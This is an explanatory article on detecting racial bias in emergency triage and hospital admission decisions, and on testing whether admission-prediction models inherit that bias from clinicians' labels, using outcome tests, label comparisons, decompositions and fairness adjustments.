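Deaths depend less on what clinicians choose to do or record. *May 2022 JC summary* (2023), from a journal club at the university UAMS, describes a national study of 247,989 adults. Black patients were less likely than white patients to receive an urgent score, but 1.26 times as likely to die in the emergency department or hospital. Their higher death rate is hard to explain if they were less ill on arrival. But worse treatment after triage could also raise it, so the figure doesn't show how much the nurses' errors contributed.

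### Why average outcomes can mislead

The economist Gary Becker proposed testing decisions by their results, a method called an outcome test. If doctors hold Black patients to a stricter standard, the Black patients they admit should turn out to need a bed more often than the white patients they admit. Researchers have applied outcome tests to lending, hiring and policing.

The test works if it compares patients at the margin, those whom doctors only just decided to admit. Researchers usually know only the average outcome for everyone admitted, including patients whose admission was never in doubt. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) explains that these averages can differ without discrimination if the groups have different distributions of risk.

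Suppose each group has 300 patients with the following chances of needing a bed:

| Chance of needing a bed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in group A | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Patients in group B | 100 | 100 | 90 | 10 |

If doctors admit everyone with at least a 20% chance of needing a bed, 65% of the patients admitted from group A need one, compared with 42% from group B. Someone using an outcome test would conclude that the doctors are too lenient with group B, although they use the same threshold for both groups.

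Now suppose doctors admit patients from group B only if they have at least a 40% chance of needing a bed. The share of the group's admitted patients who need one rises to 54%, still below group A's 65%. The test would again suggest leniency towards group B, even though doctors are turning away 100 of its patients whom they would have admitted from group A. The bias is clear among the least needy patients admitted, who have a 30% chance of needing the bed in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

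A threshold test is meant to estimate those margins. It represents each group's risks as a curve, and fits the curve and the decision threshold together to match the group's decision rate and success rate. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* applied the test to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the ordinary outcome test could give misleading results in practice.

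The method depends on assumptions about the shape of the curves, since nobody observes each person's risk. In a hospital, it would also require a reliable record of which admitted patients had needed admission. A patient who recovers on a ward might have recovered because of the admission, or might have recovered at home anyway.

### An outcome test in emergency departments

Anwar and Fang (2011), in *Testing for the Role of Prejudice in Emergency Departments Using Bounceback Rates*, avoided that difficulty by studying patients whom doctors sent home. A bounceback is a return to the emergency department within 72 hours. If doctors are too willing to discharge Black patients, more of those patients should come back.

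To get around the problem with averages, Anwar and Fang looked only at patients who had diagnostic tests before going home. In their model, the doctor admits patients whose risk of a serious problem is high, discharges those whose risk is low, and orders tests for everyone in between. The doctor chooses a test just accurate enough to settle the matter. After a negative result, the patient's risk is

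risk = *nπ* / [*nπ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *π*)]

where *π* is the risk before the test, *n* is the chance that the test misses a serious problem and *p* is the chance of a false alarm.

Suppose the doctor discharges patients at a risk of 2% and admits them at 50%. A patient who starts at 20% needs a test that misses about 6% of serious problems, while a test that misses about 17% is enough for a patient who starts at 10%. After a negative test, either patient goes home with a risk of exactly 2%. Every tested patient who goes home is therefore at the margin, and the average bounceback rate for each group equals the doctor's threshold for that group.

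Anwar and Fang applied the test to emergency visits in California and New Jersey in 2006 and 2007 and found no evidence of prejudice against Black or Hispanic patients. This is evidence against a large bias in those discharge decisions, but only if their model is roughly right. Real doctors choose from a limited set of tests, so many patients will go home with a risk well below the threshold, and the problem with averages still applies.

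The test also assumes that patients with a serious problem come back. If Black patients are less likely to return, or more likely to go to another hospital, the bounceback rate will understate the harm of sending them home. The researchers couldn't follow patients from one hospital to another in New Jersey. The result also doesn't cover the nurses' triage scores or patients who went home without tests.

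### Comparing strict and lenient doctors

Another way to find the patients at the margin is to compare strict doctors with lenient ones. If a rota decides which doctor sees which patient (quasi-random assignment), the two groups of doctors should receive similar patients. The extra patients a lenient doctor admits are then the ones a strict doctor would have sent home.

Suppose a strict and a lenient doctor each see 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients:

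| | White patients admitted | Of whom needed a bed | Black patients admitted | Of whom needed a bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict doctor | 200 | 120 | 150 | 90 |
| Lenient doctor | 250 | 130 | 200 | 110 |
| Difference | 50 | 10 | 50 | 20 |

Among patients the strict doctor admitted, 60% of each group needed a bed, so an ordinary outcome test would detect no bias. But among the extra patients the lenient doctor admitted, 20% of white patients and 40% of Black patients needed one. Borderline Black patients were sicker, which means doctors had held them to a stricter standard.

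This comparison assumes that the rota is unrelated to how ill the patients are, and that the lenient doctor would admit everyone the strict doctor would. It requires no assumption about the shape of the risk curves, but it still requires a measure of who needed a bed.

*Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* shows the promise of this approach and the limits of what we can learn about doctors from prediction models. The study used visits to a Mayo Clinic emergency department in Arizona to test whether knowing the first doctor or other provider assigned to a patient improved the predictions of ten kinds of model. The researchers trained the models on 186,094 visits and tested them on 58,151 later ones. Provider identity barely improved the predictions, raising the best model's AUROC from 0.8906 to 0.8911.

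Yet admission rates among the 44 busiest providers ranged from 24.3% to 39.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Among providers who had each seen 1,000 patients, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the providers or their patients must have differed. The researchers attribute the variation to differences in the patients, but they also report that staffing and patient flow usually determined who saw whom, which would tend to give providers similar patients. If the patients were similar, much of the variation came from the providers' own habits.

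The small change in AUROC doesn't rule this out. Most of a model's ability to rank patients comes from separating the very sick from the mildly ill, and a few points' difference between doctors barely changes that order. The result suggests that an admission model for that department loses little accuracy by ignoring who the doctor is. It doesn't show that the doctors use the same threshold. It also doesn't show that each doctor treats racial groups alike, because the researchers didn't analyse the results by race.

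It also can't show whether Black children in Boston saw strict doctors more often, though this is unlikely to explain the gap if staffing determines assignments there too.

### Less urgent scores but fewer admissions

The evidence favours some under-triage of Black adults, combined with a triage score that is generally less accurate for them. The evidence for under-triage is strongest for complaints such as chest pain, where the nurse must rely on what the patient says. The main evidence that white patients were over-triaged instead is that disparities were concentrated among patients whom the coded ESI rule rated lower risk. The California data don't support this explanation, since over-triage there was slightly more common among Black patients.

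Doctors admitted Black patients less often at a given triage score in both the Boston children's study and the three southeastern departments, whereas under-triage alone would lead to more admissions.

Both findings can be true if doctors' admission decisions also differ by race. After adjustment, about 0.6 more Black patients per 100 were under-triaged in California. Even if doctors admitted all of these extra patients, the admission rate for Black patients would rise by less than a percentage point, which a modest bias in admissions could easily outweigh.

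Alternatively, white patients may be sicker in ways that the records don't show, which would explain their more urgent scores and more frequent admissions without any mistake by nurses or doctors. This is a reasonable explanation for the Boston results alone, but it fits poorly with the adult studies in which Black patients received more intensive care after triage and died more often. Those studies covered other hospitals and older patients, so they can't rule it out for the Boston children.

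Doctors might also use tests as a substitute for admission, since a thorough evaluation can reassure them that a patient is safe to go home. This could reconcile the more intensive evaluations that Joseph and colleagues found with the lower admission rates found elsewhere. In Boston, however, doctors ordered laboratory tests at similar rates for Black, Hispanic and white children, and among the children tested, they still admitted Black and Hispanic children less often. The researchers didn't match the children on test results, so the white children may have had more abnormal results, or doctors may have required stronger evidence before admitting Black and Hispanic children.

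## How can an inherited difference be told from a real one?

Someone who has the trained model and its data can investigate a group difference more directly than a reader of published importance scores, because they can change the inputs and retrain the model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Confirm that the weight differs between the groups, not only the importance score.
2. Check how accurately staff record the input in each group.
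3. Retrain the same model on an outcome label and compare the gaps in weight.
4. Test how far the answer depends on flaws in that outcome.

### Checking the weight and the input

A developer can measure the weight of a non-urgent triage score with the direct test described earlier, changing only the score. They run the model on every test record with the score set to urgent and again with it set to non-urgent, then average the change in predictions for similar patients in each group. If the averages match, the difference in importance between groups was a measurement artefact. The model may still have inherited a gap in predictions through something other than this weight.

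The next step is to check whether staff record the input equally well in both groups. Simple counts can reveal some problems, such as a vital sign that is missing more often for one group. Measuring noise takes more work. It requires paired blood samples for an oximeter, while for a triage score, two nurses can score the same patients independently. If the nurses' errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores estimates the reliability in the formula from Phelps's theory of noisy signals.

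Suppose the correlation between two nurses' scores is 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B, and each step of true urgency raises the chance of deterioration by 10 percentage points in both groups. A linear model with the score as its only input would learn a weight of 8 points for group A and 6 for group B. This test can't detect errors that the nurses share, since two nurses who both underestimate the same children's urgency will agree.

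Noise in a recorded score weakens its link to the patient's outcome, but doesn't necessarily weaken its link to admission, because doctors read the score as written. If doctors don't allow for group B's noisier scores, the recording difference may appear in the model's weights only when the model learns from outcomes rather than admission decisions.

### Comparing two labels

The developer then retrains the model with the same patients, inputs, algorithm and settings, changing only the label. Both versions have to exclude patients without a recorded outcome, or they will be trained on different patients as well as different labels.

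The figures below are illustrative. They show the weight of a non-urgent score in log-odds.

| Label | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision: the doctor admitted the patient | −1.4 | −2.0 | 0.6 |
| Outcome: the patient turned out to need hospital care | −1.3 | −1.5 | 0.2 |

If the two rows are on a common scale, 0.2 of the gap in the decision model also exists in patients' need, and 0.4 does not. The 0.4 may be inherited from doctors' decisions, but it could instead reflect good reasons that the outcome doesn't capture, such as a child having nobody at home to watch for worsening symptoms. The 0.2 isn't necessarily an intrinsic difference, since noisy scores or a flawed outcome could also produce it.

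The estimate is also imprecise because it is a difference between two differences. If each of the four weights had a standard error of 0.1 and their errors were independent, the 95% interval for the 0.4 would run from about 0 to 0.8. But the errors are correlated because both models use the same patients. Developers can account for this by resampling the patients and refitting both models each time.

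Deaths and emergency intubations are rarer than admissions, so the outcome model has fewer cases from which to learn a separate weight for each group. Regularisation may then remove a real difference from the outcome model, which would make the gap in the decision model wrongly look inherited. Developers can check for this by cutting the number of admissions in the decision model's training data to match the number of outcomes, or by fitting both labels with an unpenalised regression that includes the interaction term.

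### Why log-odds weights may not share a scale

In the threshold model of admissions described earlier, two groups could have different log-odds weights even though doctors treated the score identically, because the unrecorded information varied more in one group. Allison's *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (1999) made this problem well known with data on biochemists' promotion to associate professor.

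*Comparing Logit & Probit Coefficients* (Williams, 2012) reproduces results in which each published article added 0.0737 to a man's log-odds of promotion but only 0.0340 to a woman's, a statistically significant difference. Universities seemed to give women less than half the credit for an article. But the women's coefficients were also closer to zero for every other input, including time in the job and the prestige of the employer. If women's promotions depended more on things missing from the data, all their coefficients would shrink by the same factor. The coefficient for time in the job was 0.74 times as large for women as for men. If the missing information explained that entire gap, correcting for it would raise the ratio for articles from 0.46 to 0.62.

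Allison proposed a test that corrects for this, but it requires the researcher to assume that at least one input has the same true effect in both groups. This assumption is hard to defend in a hospital, where doctors' responses to any of the inputs might differ between groups. An interaction term in a single model has the same problem as separate models for each group, as *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) notes in its discussion of social networks.

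The scale can also change between models of the same patients. Mood explains in *Logistic Regression* that leaving out a variable changes the other log-odds weights even if that variable is unrelated to the other inputs. Suppose an urgent triage score adds 2 to the log-odds of admission and a complication adds 4, and half the patients at each triage level have the complication.

| | Non-urgent | Urgent | Log-odds weight |
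|---|---|---|---|
| No complication | 2% | 12% | 2 |
| Complication | 50% | 88% | 2 |
| All patients, complication not recorded | 26% | 50% | 1.05 |

Leaving out the complication nearly halves the weight, although the doctors' behaviour is the same. The average change in probability is 24 percentage points in both models. The average change is therefore a better basis for comparing models that leave different amounts unexplained, as a decision model and an outcome model usually do.

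In *On group comparisons with logistic regression models*, Kuha and Mills consider the worry about log-odds "usually misplaced". They argue that the first form of the problem matters only if the researcher is interested in an unobserved continuous quantity behind the yes-or-no result. A hospital that wants to know how much a score changes the chance of admission can compare those chances directly. But if it wants to know whether doctors gave the score too much weight in their thinking, it is asking about an unobserved quantity, and Allison's objection applies.

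An average can also hide variation between patients. Long and Mustillo (2018) give the example of obesity, whose effect on diabetes could be the same for white and nonwhite patients of one age and sex but differ by race among patients of another age and sex. The change in probability is therefore worth reporting for several typical kinds of patient as well as overall.

### The comparison in percentage points

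The illustrative weights can be converted from log-odds to probabilities by assuming that half of the urgent patients in each group were admitted and half needed hospital care. A non-urgent score then lowers the chance of admission by 38.1 percentage points in group B and 30.2 in group A, a gap of 7.9. It lowers the chance of needing care by 31.8 points in group B and 28.6 in group A, a gap of 3.2. About 60% of the admission gap is therefore not matched by a difference in need, compared with two-thirds in log-odds.

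Percentage points have a weakness too, because changes measured in them shrink when the outcome is rare. If only 10% of urgent patients had the outcome, the same log-odds weights would produce changes of 7.6 and 7.1 points, a gap of just 0.5. Nearly all of the gap in admissions would then look inherited, only because the outcome was less common than admission. Developers should choose an outcome about as common as the decision, or combine several outcomes to reach a similar rate. If they can't, they should also report group B's change as a multiple of group A's.

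The developer can also compare the unchanged admission model's predictions with the outcomes, which avoids comparing weights between models. In the example where half of the urgent patients needed care, the model predicts a 12% chance for non-urgent patients in group B, of whom 18% needed care, and a 20% chance for those in group A, of whom 21% did. These predictions are too low, especially in group B, while the predictions for urgent patients are correct in both groups. A shortfall that varies with the score in this way suggests a mistaken weight. If the predictions for group B were too low by the same amount at every score, the problem would be a shift for the whole group.

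### The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Economists have used a related method since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a way to divide the wage gap between two groups. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition fits a separate linear regression for each group and splits the difference in averages into two parts:

gap = (*x̄*_A − *x̄*_B) × *b*_A + [ (*a*_A − *a*_B) + *x̄*_B × (*b*_A − *b*_B) ]

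Here *x̄* is a group's average input, *b* is its coefficient and *a* is its starting level. The first part is the gap that would remain if both groups had group A's coefficients, so it reflects differences in characteristics. The part in square brackets reflects differences in coefficients, including the starting level.

In the earlier example, doctors admit 50% of urgent patients in both groups, but 20% of non-urgent patients in group A and 10% in group B. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B have urgent scores, the admission rates are 38% and 26%, a gap of 12 points. The difference in scores accounts for 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. The coefficients account for the other 6, with 10 points from the starting level and −4 from the weight of the score.

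The result depends on choices that have nothing to do with the patients. Using group B's coefficients for the first part changes the split from 6 and 6 to 8 and 4. Coding the input as "non-urgent" instead of "urgent" still attributes 6 points to the coefficients, but assigns all 6 to the score's weight and none to the starting level. The number of points attributed to a particular weight may therefore depend on how someone coded the input.

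The coefficient part, which people often call discrimination, contains everything the characteristics don't explain. If white children are sicker in ways the record doesn't show, their coefficients will differ from Black children's even if doctors admit strictly by need. Noisy inputs and intrinsic differences have the same effect. The characteristics part can also reflect bias, because a biased nurse can lower a child's triage score before any doctor sees it.

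Running the decomposition on both labels is more informative. If coefficients account for 6 points of the gap in admissions but only 1 point of the gap in need, the other 5 points may be inherited from human decisions, with the same reservations as before.

### Replacing a radiologist's grade with patients' pain

Changing the label can show that an expert's judgement misses something. Knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint wears down, hurts Black patients in the United States more than white patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. This suggested that much of the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress, but the grades could also be missing damage in the knee. Researchers developed the grades decades ago by studying white British people.

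To test this, a research team trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays alone. The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The team trained the network on 25,049 images from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 images from another 1,295.

| Comparison | Racial gap in pain, on a 100-point scale | Share of gap explained (95% interval) |
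|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 | – |
| Patients with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 | 9% (3–16%) |
| Patients with the same network prediction | 6.1 | 43% (33–56%) |

The X-rays therefore contained signs of pain that the grades left out, and these signs were more common in Black patients. A model trained to imitate the radiologists would have learned to ignore them.

The network predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group, so it can't only have been recognising patients' race from the images and predicting more pain for Black patients. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse samples.

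The team also tested whether the weight of the network's severity score differed by group. The interaction between score and group was not statistically significant and was at most a quarter the size of the main effect. This is some evidence that a given amount of visible damage corresponds to about the same amount of pain in each group, although a moderate difference is still possible.

The comparison changes more than the label, since a neural network replaces a radiologist and a continuous score replaces five grades. Sorting the network's predictions into five categories the same sizes as the grades didn't remove its advantage, so the finer scale doesn't explain it. Training the same network on the grades alone would isolate the effect of the label. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and left more than half of the racial gap unexplained.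 Some of the remaining gap could still come from causes outside the knee.

### Diagnosed diabetes and measured diabetes

Diabetes comes closer to the two-label comparison. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) used data on about 18,000 adults from NHANES, the US health survey, between 2011 and 2018. The survey recorded whether a doctor had ever diagnosed each person with diabetes, and it gave everyone a blood test. The researchers could therefore compare a label based on diagnoses alone with one that also counted people whose blood test showed diabetes. Because the survey's testing did not depend on doctors' decisions, the second label avoids the problem of selective labels.

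A model trained to predict diagnoses from age, body mass index and race underestimated the true risk in every group, but most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Including race didn't prevent this, because the model correctly predicted who would be diagnosed. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that unequal access to care partly explains the underestimation.

With the better label, race had the opposite role. A model without race underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic people and overestimated it for white people, and including race corrected this. Whether a group input helps therefore depends on the label, so developers should choose the label before deciding whether a group difference belongs in the model.

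The published comparison concerns predictions, so it doesn't show whether the weight of body mass index also changed by group. Missed diagnoses could change it. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* cites an estimate that 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Suppose a high body mass index raises the true risk of diabetes from 5% to 20% in both groups, and doctors miss the same share of each group's cases at every body mass index. Recorded diabetes then rises by 12.6 percentage points among insured people but only 10.7 among uninsured people. The missed diagnoses therefore make the weights differ when risk is measured in percentage points, but barely in log-odds, where the weights are 1.53 for insured people and 1.50 for uninsured people.

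### How wrong would the outcome have to be?

Most hospitals have no blood test for everybody, so they need to know whether errors in the outcome could change their conclusion. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* does this by writing down how the errors arise. Its diabetes model gives each person an unobserved severity:

has diabetes if severity ≥ 0

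has a diagnosis if severity ≥ *t* + *e*

The threshold *t* is higher for uninsured people, who need worse symptoms to get a diagnosis. The term *e* is a small positive amount that varies from person to person, for instance because some avoid doctors. In this model, nobody has a false diagnosis.

The researchers couldn't determine *t* from diagnoses alone, so they chose it using the outside estimates of 29% and 16%. They then trained the model only on diagnoses and checked it against the survey's blood tests. For both insured and uninsured people, its predictions closely matched those of a regression trained on true diabetes status. An ordinary regression trained on diagnoses underestimated both groups' risk, and adding insurance as an input made its predictions worse.

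The correction worked because good outside estimates existed. Where there are none, the researchers recommend repeating the calculation with a range of plausible values (a sensitivity analysis). In a simulation of arrests and crime, a wrong assumption about how policing related to crime brought back systematic errors by neighbourhood.

When interpreting the two-label comparison, it helps to know how large an error would overturn the result. In the illustrative example, 18.2% of non-urgent patients in group B and 21.4% of those in group A had the outcome.

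- If the records missed 15% of cases among non-urgent patients in group B and none elsewhere, the true rates would be equal. The whole 0.6 gap would then be absent from need.
- If 29% of the recorded cases among those same patients were false, the gap in need would be 0.6, and there would be nothing left to call inherited.

The errors that would strengthen the case for inheritance are more plausible here than those that would remove it. In the diabetes estimates, doctors find 71% of cases among uninsured people and 84% among insured people, so the records contain about 15% fewer cases for the uninsured than they would at the insured rate. By contrast, a developer would need a specific reason to expect that 29% of recorded cases were false in one part of one group.

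### When care has shaped every outcome

Sometimes clinicians influence every outcome. Tal's *Target Specification Bias* (2023) describes a mismatch between what a model learns and what clinicians want to know. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, a doctor wants to predict the diagnosis a patient would get if everyone had timely and accurate tests, but the data come from a world where not everyone does.

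Differences in care can make a group look sicker or healthier than it is. Suppose 20% of non-urgent children in both groups would deteriorate without treatment, and admission prevents half of these cases. If doctors admit 60% of the children at risk in group A but only 30% in group B, the recorded deterioration rates will be 14% and 17%. Group B looks sicker because its children got less care. If the label is a diagnosis instead, less care makes a group look healthier because doctors miss more cases. If 20% of each group has the condition and doctors find 80% of cases in group A and 70% in group B, the recorded rates are 16% and 14%.

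Using both outcomes is therefore better than choosing one. If the developer is right about the direction of each error, the true difference in need lies between the two estimates, here between 2 points lower and 3 points higher in group B. If the gap under the decision label lies well outside that range, it probably isn't due to need.

In simulations, Mhasawade and colleagues trained a separate model on each of several imperfect labels and checked every model against all the labels. A model trained on the biased label looked equally accurate for both groups when checked against that label, but not against the true outcome or an unbiased substitute. The problem was harder to see with a noisier substitute. They found the same pattern in the synthetic version of the health cost data. Adding race to the model equalised costs between Black and white patients at the programme's referral threshold,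 but widened the gap in chronic conditions.

The method requires at least one unbiased label, and there is no way to tell from the labels alone which one that is. Numbers of diagnoses, prescriptions and specialist visits all fall when patients have poor access to care, so these labels could agree and all be wrong.

#### Bounds for missing outcomes

When some outcomes are missing, the developer can calculate the lowest and highest possible rates. Suppose the hospital knows what happened to 60 of 100 non-urgent patients in group B, and 12 of them had the outcome. The rate for all 100 is between 12%, if none of the other 40 had it, and 52%, if they all did. Assuming that those 40 were no sicker on average than the 60 narrows the range to between 12% and 20%.

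If the hospital has results for 90 of 100 similar patients in group A, and 18 of those 90 had the outcome, the same assumption gives a range of 18% to 20%. The ranges overlap, so the data don't rule out equal need. Testing the model only on patients with known outcomes wouldn't reveal this uncertainty. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites evidence that such tests can give badly wrong estimates of how a model performs in the population it is meant for.

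#### Adding a known bias

Developers can test the procedure itself by adding a bias of known size and checking whether they recover it. In the illustrative example, they could change 30% of the positive outcome labels among non-urgent patients in group B to negative. This would widen the gap in log-odds weights from 0.2 to about 0.6. If the retrained model shows a gap of only 0.3, the procedure is missing most of the bias, perhaps because of strong regularisation. Repeating the test without added bias shows how often the procedure raises a false alarm.

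The imaging studies described earlier used this technique to see how label errors spread. For each dataset and group characteristic, *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* compared ten models trained on altered labels with ten trained on the originals. In one chest X-ray dataset, errors in one sex's labels also reduced accuracy for the other sex, possibly because the model learned a separate rule for each sex and had less data for both. In the mammography study, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, when the model couldn't tell groups apart, errors in one group's labels also shifted how it represented the others. Comparing two such groups would miss the bias, because both would have the same mistaken weight.

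A method that recovers an artificial bias can still miss a real one that takes a different form, so it is best to test the method on several kinds of artificial bias, such as errors that depend on the triage score, insurance, or how ill the patient looks.

#### Vignette experiments

Researchers can avoid relying on outcomes by giving clinicians written cases, or vignettes, that differ only in the patient's group. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) calls such tests correspondence experiments and describes their use in hiring and admissions. To study a weight, researchers also need to vary the triage score.

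Suppose clinicians admit 60% of urgent cases whichever group the case mentions, but 20% of non-urgent cases from group A and 12% from group B. The score then has a weight of 40 percentage points for group A and 48 for group B. Hidden severity can't explain the difference, because the researchers wrote the cases and assigned the group at random. This result would be strong evidence that clinicians use the score differently for the two groups when judging written cases. But written cases leave out how a child looks and how crowded the department is, and clinicians who guess the purpose of the experiment may answer more carefully than they decide in practice.

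The same cases can test a model, but its response needs a comparison. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* considers label errors that depend only on group, and shows that

bias of model trained on biased label = bias of model trained on true label + effect of the label error

The effect of the label error grows with the size of the error and with how much the altered text reveals about the person's group. Even a model trained on correct labels can change its answer when the group changes, so a changed answer doesn't necessarily mean the model inherited anything from clinicians. As with the weights, the evidence of inheritance is the difference between the model trained on decisions and the one trained on outcomes.

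### Matching patterns to explanations

The table assumes that the developer has compared the weights on a common scale and that the gaps are large compared with their uncertainty.

| Observed pattern | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Importance scores differ, but changing only the input has the same effect in similar patients from both groups | Measurement artefact |
| The weight differs in percentage points but not in log-odds, or the reverse | Different starting levels or unrecorded information; a difference in how clinicians use the input is unproven |
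| The gap is similar under both labels and shrinks when staff measure the input more accurately | Recording difference |
| The gap is similar under both labels and remains when the input is accurate | Intrinsic difference, if the outcome is sound |
| The gap is large under the decision label and small under several outcomes with different flaws | Inherited difference |
| Clinicians also use the input differently by group in vignettes | Stronger evidence for an inherited difference |
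| The gap appears only under the outcome label | A recording or intrinsic difference that clinicians didn't allow for, or a biased outcome |
| The gap changes direction depending on the outcome | At least one biased outcome, or outcomes that measure different needs; the cause is undecided |
| A plausible error in the outcome would remove the difference between the two labels | No explanation yet; better outcome data are needed |

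## What should a hospital or developer do with the answer?

The right response to a group difference depends on its cause. Measurement artefacts call for better reporting, and recording differences for better data. An inherited difference is harder to fix because the error is in the label, and most standard fairness adjustments do not change it.

### Artefacts and recording differences

If the tests point to an artefact, the model needs no change. The developer should report what the input contributes for patients with the same value, along with the baseline and the uncertainty. This takes only some analysis time, whereas changing the model would do harm. In the earlier SHAP example, both groups had a weight of −2, but their importance scores were 0.92 and 0.76. To equalise the importance scores, the developer would have to change group B's weight to about −2.4. The model would then treat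 the same score differently in each group.

The best remedy for a recording difference is a better measurement, such as an oximeter that works equally well on all skin tones, because it helps clinicians as well as the model. But new equipment and training cost money, and the developer needs new data before refitting the model. In the meantime, a group-specific weight can reduce the error, as it did for family history of colorectal cancer.

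A group-specific weight has its own drawbacks. Staff have to record each patient's group, and the developer needs accurate outcomes from enough patients in both groups. The weight also goes out of date when the measurement improves. In the example based on Phelps's theory, the correct weight for group B's noisier signal was 0.5, which gave an average squared error of 0.50. If a new device made the signal as accurate as group A's, the error would fall to 0.20 with an updated weight, but only to 0.31 with the old one.

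An intrinsic difference between groups also justifies different weights. If developers can measure the cause of the difference, as they can when sitting height affects lung volume, they should use that measurement instead of the patient's group.

### Inherited differences

Replacing the label deals with the cause directly. In Obermeyer and colleagues' study, using a label based on chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected for extra support.

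Whether an admission model needs a new label depends on what the hospital uses it for. Suppose 40 of 100 patients in group B need a bed, but doctors will admit only 30. A manager predicting how many beds will fill tonight should plan for 30, and planning from a model of need would leave ten beds empty. But if the hospital uses the predictions to decide who gets a bed first, or shows them to doctors, it should use a model of need. Some hospitals may therefore want both models. A model of need requires follow-up of patients who went home, and its estimates will be less precise if the outcome is rare.

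If the triage scores are part of the problem, a hospital can retrain nurses or have a computer apply the ESI criteria, as in the rule-based simulation described earlier, although a coded rule also misses some things. Fairer scores don't correct the past admissions the model learned from. They can even create a new error if the developer doesn't retrain the model. A model that learned to raise its predictions for group B to make up for under-triage would keep raising them after the under-triage stopped.

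The remaining option is not to deploy the model. This makes sense when the predictions would influence care and the developer has no credible measure of need. However, the hospital would lose the model's benefits. The New York model identified more admissions than the nurses did, so a hospital without it would have less warning of the beds it needs. Existing disparities in doctors' decisions would also continue. But deploying a model can entrench those disparities, because if doctors follow its predictions, the next model will learn from admissions that this one influenced.

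### Why not make the weights equal?

A developer could force the model to use the same weight for everyone, but this doesn't correct a biased label. In the illustrative comparison of two labels, a non-urgent score had weights of −1.4 and −2.0 for the two groups in the admission model. If the groups are the same size, a shared weight would be about −1.7.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight based on need | −1.3 | −1.5 |
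| Error with separate weights | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Error with one weight | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If the two models' weights are on a common scale, the constraint only moves error from group B to group A. It doesn't correct a stricter threshold for group B, and it makes the predictions worse if the difference is intrinsic or comes from how the data were recorded.

### Fairness adjustments in emergency admission models

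Most fairness adjustments change how a model performs in each group without targeting particular weights. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) tested two such adjustments on 160,016 adult visits to Beth Israel Deaconess and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital. Several of the researchers also worked on the Boston children's study.

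The first method, multicalibration, adjusts the predictions of a finished model. It divides each group of patients into bands by predicted risk, compares the predicted and actual admission rates in each band, and changes the predictions until the gaps are within a set limit. The second method is used during training to find models that are accurate overall and have a low false-negative rate in the group where that rate is highest. Here, a false negative means that doctors admitted a patient the model predicted would go home.

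Lett and colleagues applied each method in two ways. The marginal version protected groups defined by race, ethnicity or gender separately, while the intersectional version protected combinations such as Black women. A model can perform well for Black patients as a whole and for women as a whole, but still perform badly for Black women. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times, each time training on a random half of the data and testing on the other half. These are the averages across the combined groups:

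| | No adjustment | Marginal | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, Beth Israel Deaconess | 8.3 points | 7.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Calibration error, Boston Children's | 11.1 points | 8.6 points | 8.0 points |
| False-negative rate, Beth Israel Deaconess | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| False-negative rate, Boston Children's | 10.8% | – | 10.2% |

The intersectional version reduced calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual admission rates, by 22% among the adults and 28% among the children. It reduced false negatives by about 12% and 6%, respectively.

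These improvements caused little loss of overall accuracy, since the AUROC stayed within 0.01 of the original. At Boston Children's, however, reducing false negatives made the model somewhat less precise when the threshold for predicting admission was very high. La Cava, Lett and Wan (2023), in *Fair admission risk prediction with proportional multicalibration*, also found almost no loss of accuracy with a related method.

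The remaining errors are large. Lett and colleagues set the limit for multicalibration at 1 percentage point, but the average error in patients the model hadn't seen was 6.5 points or more. The results for the smallest groups are also uncertain. Among American Indian and Alaska Native men at Beth Israel Deaconess, the intersectional version had an error of 9.7 points, but the 95% interval was 3.3 to 15.9.

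A developer also has to choose which kind of fairness to pursue. When admission rates differ between groups, a model generally can't equalize calibration, false-negative rates and false-positive rates all at once. Shin and colleagues (2026) found this kind of trade-off in models built from 126,819 emergency visits. Reweighting the training data reduced the gap in error rates between age groups by more than 80%, but made the models less accurate. Multicalibration reduced the calibration gaps by age and sex, but didn't consistently reduce the gaps in error rates.

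### Calibration to a biased decision

Lett and colleagues' label was admission, so their adjustments made the models match doctors' decisions more closely. That could move the predictions closer to patients' needs or further from them. Suppose two groups of the same size have the same needs, but doctors admit fewer patients from group B. A model that can't tell the groups apart predicts the same average risk for both. If the developer then calibrates it separately by group, group B gets lower average predictions than the other group, despite having the same needs.

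| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a bed | 40% | 40% |
| Patients whom doctors admit | 40% | 30% |
| Average prediction before calibration | 35% | 35% |
| Average prediction after calibration | 40% | 30% |

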